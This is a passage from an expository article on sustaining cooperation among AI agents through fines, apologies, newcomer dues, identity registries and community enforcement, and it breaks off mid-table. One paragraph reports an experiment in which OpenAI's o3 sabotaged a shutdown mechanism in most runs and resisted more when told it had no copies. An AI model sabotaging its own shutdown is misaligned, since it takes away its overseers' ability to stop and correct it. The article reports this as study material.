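A also has to be willing to pay. If refusing would end cooperation for good, A would lose R − P in every round from the next one on, so it would pay up to (R − P)/(1 − δ), which is 20 points.

| Moves the log gets wrong | Smallest fine that deters | Honest agent's average payment per round |
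|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.22 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 2.78 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 3.70 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 11.11 | 4.44 |

The necessary fine exceeds 20 points only when the log records more than about 44 per cent of moves incorrectly. If the errors affect both agents equally, each receives as much in mistaken fines as it pays, so cooperation is still worth 3 points a round on average. If the log misrecords A's moves more often than B's, A steadily loses points to B even though both are honest.

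The 20-point limit assumes that B would end cooperation permanently if A refused to pay, but both agents would want to renegotiate that threat. B could threaten a round of penance instead. A would pay up to 3 points to avoid that, so B could still collect a fine of 2.47. B also prefers the fine, because penance would bring it only 2 points.

Any payment between 2 and 3 points leaves both agents better off than penance. A therefore has a reason to bargain, but if it gets the fine down to 2 points, the fine no longer deters defection. An even split would set the fine at 2.5 points, which is barely enough. B would do better to fix the amount in advance and have its program reject lower offers. If the log records more than about 13 per cent of moves incorrectly, the fine has to exceed 3 points to deter defection, and one round of penance is no longer a sufficient threat.

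### Compensation and false claims

A fine depends on what A gains by defecting, whereas compensation depends on what B loses, which is R − S, or 3 points in the running example. Compensation would deter A here, because 3 points is more than the minimum fine of 2.47. But compensation does not rise when defections become harder to detect. If the log detected only half of A's defections and still had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the fine would have to be at least 4.94 points, and compensation of 3 points would no longer deter A.

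Compensation can also be too high. Suppose that only A's deliveries are in dispute, and that B loses 20 points without A's file because it needs the file to fulfil a contract of its own. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest A loses an average of 1 point a round under full compensation, compared with 0.12 under the smallest fine that deters defection. The prospect of further false alarms also reduces the value to A of continuing the relationship to only about 11 points more than constant mutual defection, so A would rather leave than pay 20.

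When B's loss is smaller than A's gain, A can compensate B in full and still benefit from defecting. If withholding a file one day would save A 4 points and lose B only 1, A can withhold it, give B 1 point, and keep the other 3. B then does as well as if A had delivered the file, and A does better. A fine large enough to prevent every defection would also prevent this one.

Either kind of payment gives B a reason to make false claims of injury. If B's word is enough to prove a claim, B can refuse to acknowledge any deliveries and collect 2.47 points a day in fines on top of its normal 3. Compensation also tempts B to exaggerate its losses, which it knows better than A does. Penance rewards false claims too, because B gains 2 points from a round of penance that A did not owe. Signed receipts or a shared log can prevent false claims about deliveries, and agreeing on the amount of compensation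 in advance can prevent exaggeration.

A third safeguard is to pay the fine to an outsider, so that B gains nothing from a false claim. Each agent then loses a net 0.12 points a round to false alarms, which lowers the value of cooperation to 2.88.

| Response to one defection | A's loss | B's gain | Pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| One round of penance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
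| Fine of 2.47 paid to B | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Compensation of 3 paid to B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fine of 2.47 paid to an outsider | 2.47 | 0 | 2.47 |

Paying an outsider also brings back the problem of renegotiation. A could offer B 1 point to withdraw its claim, which would leave both better off. B would then again have a reason to make false claims, and A would lose less by defecting. To prevent this, the agents could make claims irrevocable or have a third party hold a deposit.

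### Why a free apology fails

If A made a mistake on day forty-one, it could tell B so and apologise. Apologies that carry no penalty might help if only honest agents made them. But if B resumes cooperation after every apology, A can defect and apologise every day, earning 5 points a round while B gets nothing.

If each apology instead comes with a payment to B, an agent that defects and apologises every day earns 5 points minus the payment. The payment has to exceed 2 points to make this worse than cooperating. An honest agent has to apologise only after accidents, so it pays much less in total. An apology that comes with a payment can therefore signal good intentions.

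Much of the research on costly apologies uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Defecting saves c, so an apology has to cost more than c.

### Simulations of costly apology

In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated 100 players who tended to copy players more successful than themselves. They set the cost of cooperating at 1, the benefit at 2 and the error rate at 5 per cent. After each round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing.

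The strategy they proposed, COMA, pays 1 point before the first round to arrange a commitment to long-term cooperation. If the partner refuses the commitment, the two do not play. Once committed, a player who defects while its partner cooperates has to pay the partner 2 points as an apology. If it does not apologise, it must pay a penalty of 2.5 points, and the relationship ends. Han and colleagues compared COMA with a strategy that also apologises but arranges no commitment, so its partners face no penalty for refusing to apologise. The table shows how much of the time each strategy prevailed in the population.

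| Strategy | With commitments | Without commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and apologises for mistakes | 75% | 23% |
| Agrees to cooperate, then defects without apologising | 6% | 48% |
| Refuses to commit and always defects | 10% | 18% |
| Always defects and always apologises | 5% | 8% |
| Always cooperates | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperates but never apologises for mistakes | Not included | 2% |

Without commitments, the most successful players defected and did not apologise. Their partners could punish them only by ending the relationship, after the exploitation had already happened. Han and colleagues calculate that, even with few errors, the benefit of cooperation would have to be more than six times its cost for apology alone to have an advantage over these players.

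With commitments and the settings in the table, COMA has the advantage over players who always defect and apologise only if each apology makes them give up more than about 1.08 points. For COMA to have the advantage over players who agree to cooperate and then defect without apologising, the penalty for not apologising must exceed about 2.15 points. The best number of points to give up for an apology was also higher with commitments than without, and rose with the benefit of cooperation.

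Han and colleagues then added tit for tat, generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift to the population. COMA was the most common strategy at every error rate they tested, up to 20 per cent. When they removed COMA, defectors took over.

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) varied the cost of an apology and what players did after an agreement broke down. Arranging an agreement cost 0.25 points, and a defector paid its partner 4 points for breaking one. The costs and benefits of cooperation were the same as before.

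Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game if the partner broke one. This strategy did better than ending the relationship after a breach. Cooperation was also higher than in a population that could not make agreements, even though a single accident was enough to end an agreement.

When players could apologise, the results depended on the price:

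- Below 1 point, the cost of cooperating, players who repeatedly defected and apologised took over. Cooperation fell below the level that agreements had achieved without apologies.
- Between 1 and 4 points, players who kept their agreements and apologised for mistakes did best, and cooperation rose.
- Above 4 points, apologising cost more than breaking the agreement, but it could still be worthwhile because it preserved the relationship. With 10 per cent errors, players who apologised remained the most successful up to a price of about 7 points. Beyond that, players who refused to apologise and retaliated did better.

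As with voluntary fines, the upper limit exists because a player will not pay more to save a relationship than it is worth. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how large an apology to offer and how large a one to demand. Demanding a larger apology than one offered was always a bad strategy.

Both models assume that someone can collect the penalty from a player who breaks a commitment. An enforcer with that power could also collect a fine directly, so the simulations do not show that apology can replace enforcement. Apology lets players settle accidents at a smaller loss without ending the agreement. *Words are not Wind* (2023) studies public commitments backed by reputation. High levels of cooperation evolved wherever the benefit exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and making the arrangement. With a 5 per cent rate of perception errors, however, cooperation declined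 when the benefit was very high relative to the cost of the arrangement, because defecting strategies spread.

Perception errors are difficult for any apology system, because A does not know it has anything to apologise for. If B's log wrongly shows that a file is missing, B will wait for an apology that never comes. B could notify A and give it time to pay, but B could then also demand apologies for files that had arrived.

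### Apologies that are hard to fake

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes from models of human guilt that an apology can work if it requires a sacrifice, is hard to fake, or both. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* gives the example of two people who share meat. If one keeps a catch after an especially hungry day, such an apology can prevent the other from withholding meat next time and starting a series of retaliations.

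AI agents could combine a penalty for apologizing with evidence in the same way. Suppose B can detect half of all false apologies, perhaps by checking them against a crash log that A cannot alter, and demands a round of penance whenever it detects one. At δ = 0.9, a deliberate defector then expects to lose 1.35 points through penance, so the apology itself has to deduct only 0.65 points to cancel the 2-point gain from defecting. If B could detect three quarters of false apologies, a genuine apology could carry no penalty.

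## Agents that can change or copy their identity

Penance, fines and apologies work only if A keeps the same identity. Suppose A defects on day forty-one and then whitewashes, returning the next day under a new name. If B cooperates with strangers, A avoids the round of penance in which it would lose 3 points and can defect again at once. By changing its name every day, it can earn 5 points a day indefinitely.

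A harsher punishment would not help, because A could escape it in the same way. No sanction can make an agent lose more than it would by starting again under a new name. That loss is the price of the name plus whatever newcomers lose compared with agents in good standing. By the earlier calculation, A would pay a fine of up to 20 points if refusing meant losing B's cooperation for good. If a new name costs 1 point and B treats strangers well, A will pay a fine of no more than 1 point, which is too little to deter a gain of 2.

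### A market with replaceable names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names for free. In its model, members of a large population meet in new random pairs each round. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, that player gets 2 and its partner gets −1. So defecting always raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

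After every round, a share α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Players do not know when they will leave, so 1 − α works like a discount factor. They can see the full history of every name, but they cannot tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

If names are fixed, punishing the individual is enough. Everyone cooperates, except that a player who broke the rule in the last round must cooperate while its next partner defects. This penance lasts one round and benefits the next partner instead of the injured one. A defector gains 1 point and then loses 2 if it is still in the market, so the rule deters defection whenever α is at most one half. The rule also tolerates errors, since players still average at least 0.98 points a round if 1 per cent of moves go wrong.

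This rule fails when agents can change their names freely, because a defector can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it again. It then earns 2 points every round, while honest players earn 1.

Under collective punishment, everybody defects forever after any defection by anyone, so a new name offers no protection. Without errors, full cooperation is again an equilibrium for α up to one half. But a single mistake now ends cooperation for the whole market. With 1,000 players and one wrong move in a thousand, the chance of a first round without a mistake is only 37 per cent. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help, because a large population makes a mistake in almost every round and would hardly ever stop punishing. A single malicious player could also end cooperation on purpose.

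### Newcomer dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may defect. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans in good standing. A player that breaks the rule, even by accident, takes a new name and pays the dues again.

Veterans do not collect dues in every round, because the dues only have to make a name change unprofitable. A random signal that all players see determines whether dues apply in a given round, which happens with probability q. Comparing a defector's gain with its loss gives the smallest sufficient q, here for a large population without errors.

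1. Defecting gains a player 1 point now.
2. With probability 1 − α the player is still there in the next round, but as a newcomer. If dues apply, it does worse than it would have done as a veteran.
3. With probability 1 − α its partner is a veteran, who defects on it. The player gets −1 instead of 1 and loses 2 points.
4. With probability α its partner is another newcomer. The player gets 1 point from mutual cooperation, whereas a veteran would have collected 2. It loses 1 point.

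The expected loss is (1 − α)q[2(1 − α) + α], or (1 − α)(2 − α)q. Dues therefore deter defection if

q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If 5 per cent of players leave each round, dues have to apply in 54 per cent of rounds. Adding a 5 per cent error rate raises this to about 61 per cent, because veterans sometimes fail to collect dues from newcomers or defect on one another by accident.

Every defection lowers a pair's combined score by 1 point. A randomly chosen player is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), and such a veteran defects with probability q. Multiplying these probabilities gives an average loss of α/(2 − α) points per player and round. A player stays for 1/α rounds on average, so the average loss over its stay is 1/(2 − α) points.

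| Players replaced each round | Average stay | Rounds in which dues apply | Loss of value per round | Loss per player over its stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.5% | 0.50 points |
| 5% | 20 | 54% | 2.6% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 10 | 58% | 5.3% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 5 | 69% | 11.1% | 0.56 |

The loss is small in a market with stable membership but grows quickly with turnover. If more than about 38 per cent of players leave each round, q would have to exceed 1, so dues of this kind would no longer deter defection. That could be a problem for AI agents that exist only for the length of a task.

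Dues can take other forms. Friedman and Resnick report that sellers on the auction site eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and that people trading playing cards online expected the partner without a reputation to send first. B could ask unknown agents to deliver their data before B releases any computing time. In the simultaneous game, B could demand one round of penance from every new name. A would then lose 3 points whether or not it changed its name, but an honest newcomer would also lose 3 points.

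### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better than newcomer dues if agents can change names freely, mistakes occur at a small fixed rate, and the population is large enough to produce many mistakes per round. Punishing real newcomers seems wasteful, but under these conditions a rule that spared them would not do substantially better. The proof covers values of α below 0.3 and rests on two observations.

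A single defection makes little difference to how players treat the next round's newcomers, because so many defections happen by accident. A defector that changes its name can therefore expect roughly the same treatment as any other newcomer. Newcomers must do worse than veterans on average to discourage agents from defecting and then changing their names.

Second, the most efficient way to create this gap is for veterans to defect on newcomers. The newcomer loses 2 points, but the veteran gains 1. Starting newcomers with small transactions until they have built a reputation is less efficient, since nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

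Players could do slightly better by waiving the dues after any round without a defection. But in a market of 1,000 players with a 1 per cent error rate, such a round occurs only about once in 23,000 rounds.

### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

Charging for names avoids the wasted value, since a fee only moves money. If the market divides the fees equally among its current players, an honest player can expect to get its fee back over time. But players who expect to leave early will not recover theirs, and the payments give others a reason to stay after they have lost interest.

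The market could keep the fees or give them to charity instead, but then the right amount depends on how much each player values money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and wealthy players value a unit of money at only a hundredth of what poor players do. A fee has to be at least 111 units to deter a wealthy player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player gains at most 10 points from its whole stay, so it would not join at that price. A fee of less than 10 would let poor players in, but wealthy ones would defect and pay it again each time. An operator with a large budget poses the same problem in a market of AI agents. The market could also require a deposit that defectors forfeit, but somebody would then have to judge who defected.

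Friedman and Resnick prefer to let players commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one special pseudonym for each arena, such as one auction site or one group of forums. Other players cooperate with holders of these pseudonyms and defect on everyone else. Nobody has to apply for one, but refusing signals an intention to change names. Players can then punish individual defectors effectively again, and newcomers no longer have to put up with defection before others cooperate with them.

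The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which pseudonym. The player creates a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking the signatures. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, then sends the disguised key to the intermediary in a request signed with its real identity. The intermediary checks that this player has not applied before and signs the disguised key. The player then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a key the intermediary has never seen.

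This scheme works only if the intermediary is a monopolist or rival issuers share their lists of applicants. The intermediary may also be able to guess who owns a new pseudonym from when it appears. Broad arenas make a bad record harder to escape, but they also let others connect activities that a person would rather keep separate. People can also apply twice by borrowing somebody else's identity. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the operator's identity, since a program can generate any number of keys.

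### Whitewashers in an evolving population

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 to study what happens when successful strategies spread. Tit for tat cooperates with every stranger, so a whitewasher that defects in each round and then changes its name always gets 5. At δ = 0.9, the whitewasher earns 50 points, while a tit-for-tat agent playing another earns 30, so whitewashers can invade a population of tit-for-tat agents.

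Cooperating with only some strangers, chosen at random, does not prevent the invasion, because a whitewasher does better than the natives unless the natives refuse all strangers. A group of tit-for-tat agents can still enter a population of whitewashers if its members play more than a third of their games with one another.

Tit for tat resists whitewashers if the fee for a new name exceeds (T − R)/δ, or 2.22 points at δ = 0.9. This threshold equals the smallest fine that deters a defection when every defection is detected. If the fee is between 2.22 and 4 points, a constant defector still does best to change its name every round, but it earns less than a cooperator. Above 4 points, the fee exceeds the 4 extra points from meeting a cooperator, so the defector keeps its old name and earns 1 point a round.

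Feldman and Chuang also model a population that shares records. In each round of a donation game, one player in each pair decides whether to help the other. Discriminators help players whose last recorded choice was to help, and help strangers with probability p. If half the players start with good records, discriminators can defeat whitewashers only if p is below one half, and even a p that low may not be enough. If everyone starts with a good record, discriminators can win at higher values of p.

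Longer games favour whitewashers. An ordinary defector receives less and less help as its record worsens, but a whitewasher always looks new.

Once the whitewashers are gone, the average payoff is p times what it would be if everyone always helped. Keeping p below one half therefore sacrifices more than half the possible gain, far more than is lost through dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. A discriminator that refuses to help a stranger gets a bad score, so others refuse to help it, whereas a veteran that collects dues in their model keeps its good standing.

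### Which part of an AI agent to punish

These models assume a single player behind each name. With an AI agent, B could direct its response at several different things.

| Target | What it is | Whom retaliation could deter | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that determine how a model behaves | The developer, if it loses customers | Switch to another model |
| Running instance | One copy at work, with its own task and history | That copy, while it runs | Start another copy |
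| Memory | Stored records that a later copy can read | An agent that needs those records to work | Delete them or restore a backup |
| Account | A name, its keys, its funds and its reputation | Whoever would lose those assets | Open another account |
| Operator | The person or firm the agent acts for | The operator, if it can change the agent | Hide the connection |

Boycotting the weights would mean refusing every agent built on A's model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that punishment at this level falls on innocent instances of the model. A boycott also puts little pressure on A's operator, who can switch to another model. But the weights are still useful as evidence. If several agents built on one model have defected without provocation, B has reason to be careful with the next, for example by asking it to deliver first.

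Punishing a single instance has the opposite weakness. According to the same analysis, a user can open a new chat window or account and repeat the offence. Punishment also has to come while the instance is still running. Even grim trigger requires δ to be at least one half in the running example, so withholding cooperation cannot deter an instance with less than an even chance of lasting another round, unless the instance cares about what happens to its successors.

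Memory matters mainly because it lets an agent connect a punishment with its offence. Suppose agent A follows contrite tit for tat and defects against agent B, and A's operator then restores it from a backup made before it defected. A no longer knows that it is in bad standing, so B's retaliation starts the same feud that a perception error would, unless both agents use a shared log.

An account is the easiest target because B can see it. Retaliation against it can take away a balance, a good record or a place in the market, but the operator loses no more than it would spend to replace them. The operator is the most durable target because restarts and copies do not change who receives the payoffs, but B first has to identify the operator.

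*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this link between an agent's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. They argue that it is necessary but not sufficient, because an operator may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful operator cannot foresee or check every decision its agent makes. For this reason, the law punishes employees as well as employers. They also want a "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can reach the unit that made the decision.

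Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, think the law only has to divide rights and duties among humans. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI agents themselves respond to penalties. Arbel and his co-authors argue that they do, because an agent that adapts to obstacles and costs will also adapt to a fine that hinders its task. That is plausible if the agent plans ahead and learns of the fine in time, but a fixed program won't adapt, so B can only hope to influence its operator.

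### Copies and shared records

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of copies with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna does not deter her, and the twins should count as two agents. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, they should count as one agent, because Anna will confess to what Betty did and transfer her own assets to Betty to keep them safe.

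The same test applies to copies of A. If two operators run separate copies for their own purposes, B should keep separate records. If one operator runs both, B should keep one record for both. Otherwise the operator can send its trade through the second copy while the first does penance, and lose little.

It is less clear whether a copy cares what happens to other copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often when told they had no other copies. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But small changes in wording can affect a model's behavior for many reasons,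 so B should not rely on one copy to behave well for another's sake.

Shared records help B detect cheating. In the earlier example, B needed about 50 rounds to reach odds of 19 to 1 that its partner was cheating, when the partner deliberately defected in 10 per cent of them. Ten copies following the same rule provide that much evidence in five rounds if their accidents are independent.

Shared punishment is riskier. If one operator runs twenty honest agents that each err in 5 per cent of rounds, at least one errs in 64 per cent of rounds. Suspending all twenty after any single failure would stop most of the trade, as collective punishment did in Friedman and Resnick's market. B can avoid this by keeping one record for the operator but charging the operator separately for each defection.

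An operator can also prepare names in advance and discard them one at a time. Dues still work if they are required for each name, but a rule that only requires a name to be a month old does not, because the operator can register a hundred names on the same day and wait.

### Updates, sales and successors

An update can change everything about an agent except its name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain. They do not settle how much an agent can change and still count as the same agent, but B does not need an answer if it uses A's record to predict what A will do. Suppose that one update in ten turns a cooperative agent into a constant defector. If a file goes missing the day after an update, the probability that A has become a defector is about 68 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without an update.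 That is the same as the probability for a stranger in the earlier example. B should therefore ask its partners to announce updates, and be less lenient for a few rounds after each one.

Suppose that A defects on purpose, and its operator replaces it with a corrected program before B retaliates. The successor has done nothing wrong, but if B cancels the penance, operators can escape any punishment by announcing a replacement, which amounts to whitewashing without a change of name. The operator still owes the round of penance or the fine, because it kept the 5 points from the defection. After that is settled, B can judge the new program on its own conduct. The successor has to know about the debt, or it will mistake the penance for an attack.

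The same applies if the operator sells the name. A buyer should be able to see what is still owed under the name and pay less for it. Such sales are not always harmful. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which an owner who can sell a name privately has a reason to behave well until it exits.

Companies already solve part of this problem, since a firm remains liable for its debts even if all its staff have changed. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp". It would have publicly identified human owners, and it could own property and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to reach their goals, so they would have a reason to give the certificate only to systems that share those goals. Arbel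 and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of resources, leaving those with coherent goals, but no A-corps exist yet to test this. The disclosure of owners is the more dependable part of the proposal, because without it a new A-corp would be just another identity that is easy to replace.

### Identifiers and registries in practice

Most proposals for identifying AI agents try to connect several of these layers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving each instance, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own ID as well as a model number.

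*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of identifying agents into three parts. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent. Certification provides assurance about the agent's properties, such as the tools it can use. An agent ID identifies the specific instance and links to this information. The operator's name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, for example for a lawsuit. An agent harmed by a defection could then retaliate against the defector's account and still have a way to reach the operator behind it.

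Chan and colleagues found no system for authentication between agents comparable to the logins people use. Identity information attached to an agent's output is not secure either, since others can strip metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which only have meaning within one provider's domain, from global ones that work across the internet. An agent with only local identifiers can leave a bad record behind by moving to another provider.

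*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record contains a permanent identifier, the base model and its version, the human operator, and the associated works. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends recording more information about agents that handle money, including the tasks the agent may perform, its authority over a wallet, and evidence of its past behavior.

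The best evidence of how a registry works in practice comes from ERC-8004, a protocol for recording agents and their reputations on public blockchains. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026, and anyone can register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
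|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and identities are easy to create in bulk. One Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents. But holding many identities is not by itself a sign of abuse. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

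The protocol forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be independent, since a platform might fund wallets for unrelated users. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than separate opinions. At least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each blockchain came without proof of a payment or a completed task.

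Reviews can destroy a good record as easily as they create one. The protocol reports an unweighted average and puts almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. B could use such a score to retaliate against A far out of proportion to one missing file, and a competitor that A had never harmed could use one to ruin A's record.

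An agent's bad record also does not carry over from one blockchain to another. Agents can list their identities on other chains, but the protocol does not verify the list, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of agents registered on more than one chain. If B met A through this registry, B would do better to rely on its own records and treat an unfamiliar name as a newcomer, whatever its score.

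Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a verifiable transaction, that influencing a score cost more when more money depends on it, and that the protocol limit the influence of each person or firm instead of each address. They did not test these changes. To limit the influence of each person or firm, the protocol could group addresses by their source of funds, but an operator could evade this by funding its wallets separately. Verified identities would be harder to evade, but they would require an issuer that everyone trusts, and ERC-8004 was designed to work without one.

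## Punishment by third parties

Suppose A trades in a market of 1,000 agents and meets a random partner each day. After the missing file, A and B meet only about once every 1,000 days. If B defects at each of those meetings, A loses about 0.02 points in present value at δ = 0.9, far less than the 2 points it gains by defecting. A has a reason to deliver only if agents it has not harmed also respond. *The Evolution of Norms* uses the term "social norms" for rules that include sanctions by such third parties.

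### Contagion

Third parties can punish a defector without knowing who it is. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes the rule behind this result. An agent cooperates until either side defects in one of its exchanges, and from then on it defects on everyone. If A defects on B, B defects on its next partner, which defects on its own next partner, until the defections reach A.

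If A defects once on day forty-one and everyone follows this rule, the average number of agents that defect grows as follows.

| Day | 42 | 43 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that defect | 2 | 4 | 16 | 62 | 227 | 643 | 984 |

The same thing happens if A's job merely crashed. One accident ends nearly all cooperation in the market within two weeks, and nothing restores it.

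If A is a deliberate defector, it can spend those two weeks defecting on a new partner every day, usually getting 5 points each time until the contagion reaches its new partners. At δ = 0.9, that earns A about 35 points, compared with 30 from cooperating. In a market of this size, contagion deters A only if δ is at least about 0.93.

Contagion also relies on victims to pass the defection on, which a patient victim may not want to do. On day forty-two, 998 agents still cooperate. B could gain 2 points by defecting on one of them, but doing so would hasten the collapse of a market it depends on. Kandori's solution requires that an agent lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, so that victims defect to protect themselves. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. In the running example, an agent loses only 1 point by cooperating with a defector.

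Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, all agents see the same random signal, which sometimes triggers an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. The designer makes amnesties just frequent enough that an agent that has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent that has seen a defection then prefers to defect, because others are already spreading defection and its own makes less difference. At δ = 0.99, the market of 1,000 would need an amnesty after about 6 per cent of rounds.

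Amnesties also let the market recover from accidents, but only if accidents are rare. If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, a market of 1,000 agents has about one accident a round. Defection then spreads to most agents within ten rounds, while an amnesty comes only every sixteen rounds on average, so most agents would be defecting more than half the time. If a few agents always defect, an agent that has met several of them may conclude that many agents will defect whatever happens, and so see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.

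*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a milder kind of contagion, in which an agent becomes a permanent defector after a failed exchange only with some probability. An exchange fails whenever either side defects, and sometimes when both cooperate. Agents can see which of a partner's past exchanges succeeded, but not who caused a failure. They can also see from the partner's history whether it has become a permanent defector. New agents start as cooperators.

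Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that no other rule does better for long-lived agents, as long as partners never settle for an outcome when they could sustain one that is better for both. The table applies their formula to the running payoffs with different values of T, the payoff from defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation would be worth 3 points a round if nobody ever became a defector.

| Success rate when both cooperate | T = 5 | T = 4 | T = 3.5 |
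|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | No cooperation | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| 95% | No cooperation | 2.77 | 2.93 |
| 90% | No cooperation | 2.39 | 2.85 |

With T at 5, any noise rules out cooperation. Two agents that always trade with each other fare better, because their failures do not spread to innocent agents. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are comparatively good at supporting exchanges where cheating gains little, and fixed partnerships at supporting those where it gains more. B could buy cheap data from strangers but should get its most valuable data from a regular supplier.

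### What a record has to contain

Agents can choose their response better if they know what their partner did before. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how much a record has to contain. In its model, two agents that meet see only each other's records, which occasionally contain errors.

The simplest record lists only an agent's own actions. Suppose agent A's record shows a defection, and agent C defects on A, as the community wants it to. C's record now shows a defection too. C's next partner, D, cannot tell that C was punishing A, so D defects on C, and D's record then shows a defection as well. According to Clark and colleagues, ratings on eBay have this weakness because users rate a partner without knowing how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

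A richer record also lists what the partner did in each exchange. Clark and colleagues' rule for such records gives each agent a good or bad standing:

1. Two agents in good standing cooperate with each other. If either is in bad standing, both defect.
2. An agent keeps its good standing after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and loses it after any other recorded outcome.
3. An agent in bad standing recovers after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection.

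When C meets A, both defect, so C's record shows mutual defection and C stays in good standing. C also has no reason to cooperate, since A is about to defect and C would get 0 instead of 1. If agents live long enough and errors are rare enough, rules of this kind can support any common action that gives agents a higher payoff than they could guarantee themselves, including cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

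The second instruction can penalize victims. If A accidentally defects on B while both are in good standing, B is recorded as having cooperated with a defector and loses its standing along with A. The record does not include A's standing at the time, so B looks the same as an agent that wrongly spared a partner in bad standing.

### When an agent's own actions are enough

With the poorer records, a recorded defection harms an agent equally whether its partner cooperated or defected. An agent will therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors only if it gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. In the running example, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so each agent either cooperates with everyone or defects on everyone. A bad record then has no consequences, so everyone defects.

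Clark and colleagues find that even when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, one of two further conditions must hold. Either the gain from defecting on a cooperator is smaller than the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 2 points here, or the gain from defecting on a defector is much larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator. When T is 5, the gain from defecting on a defector has to exceed 4 points. The table varies T and also S, which is the payoff from cooperating with a defector.

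| T | S | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector | Can own-action records support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
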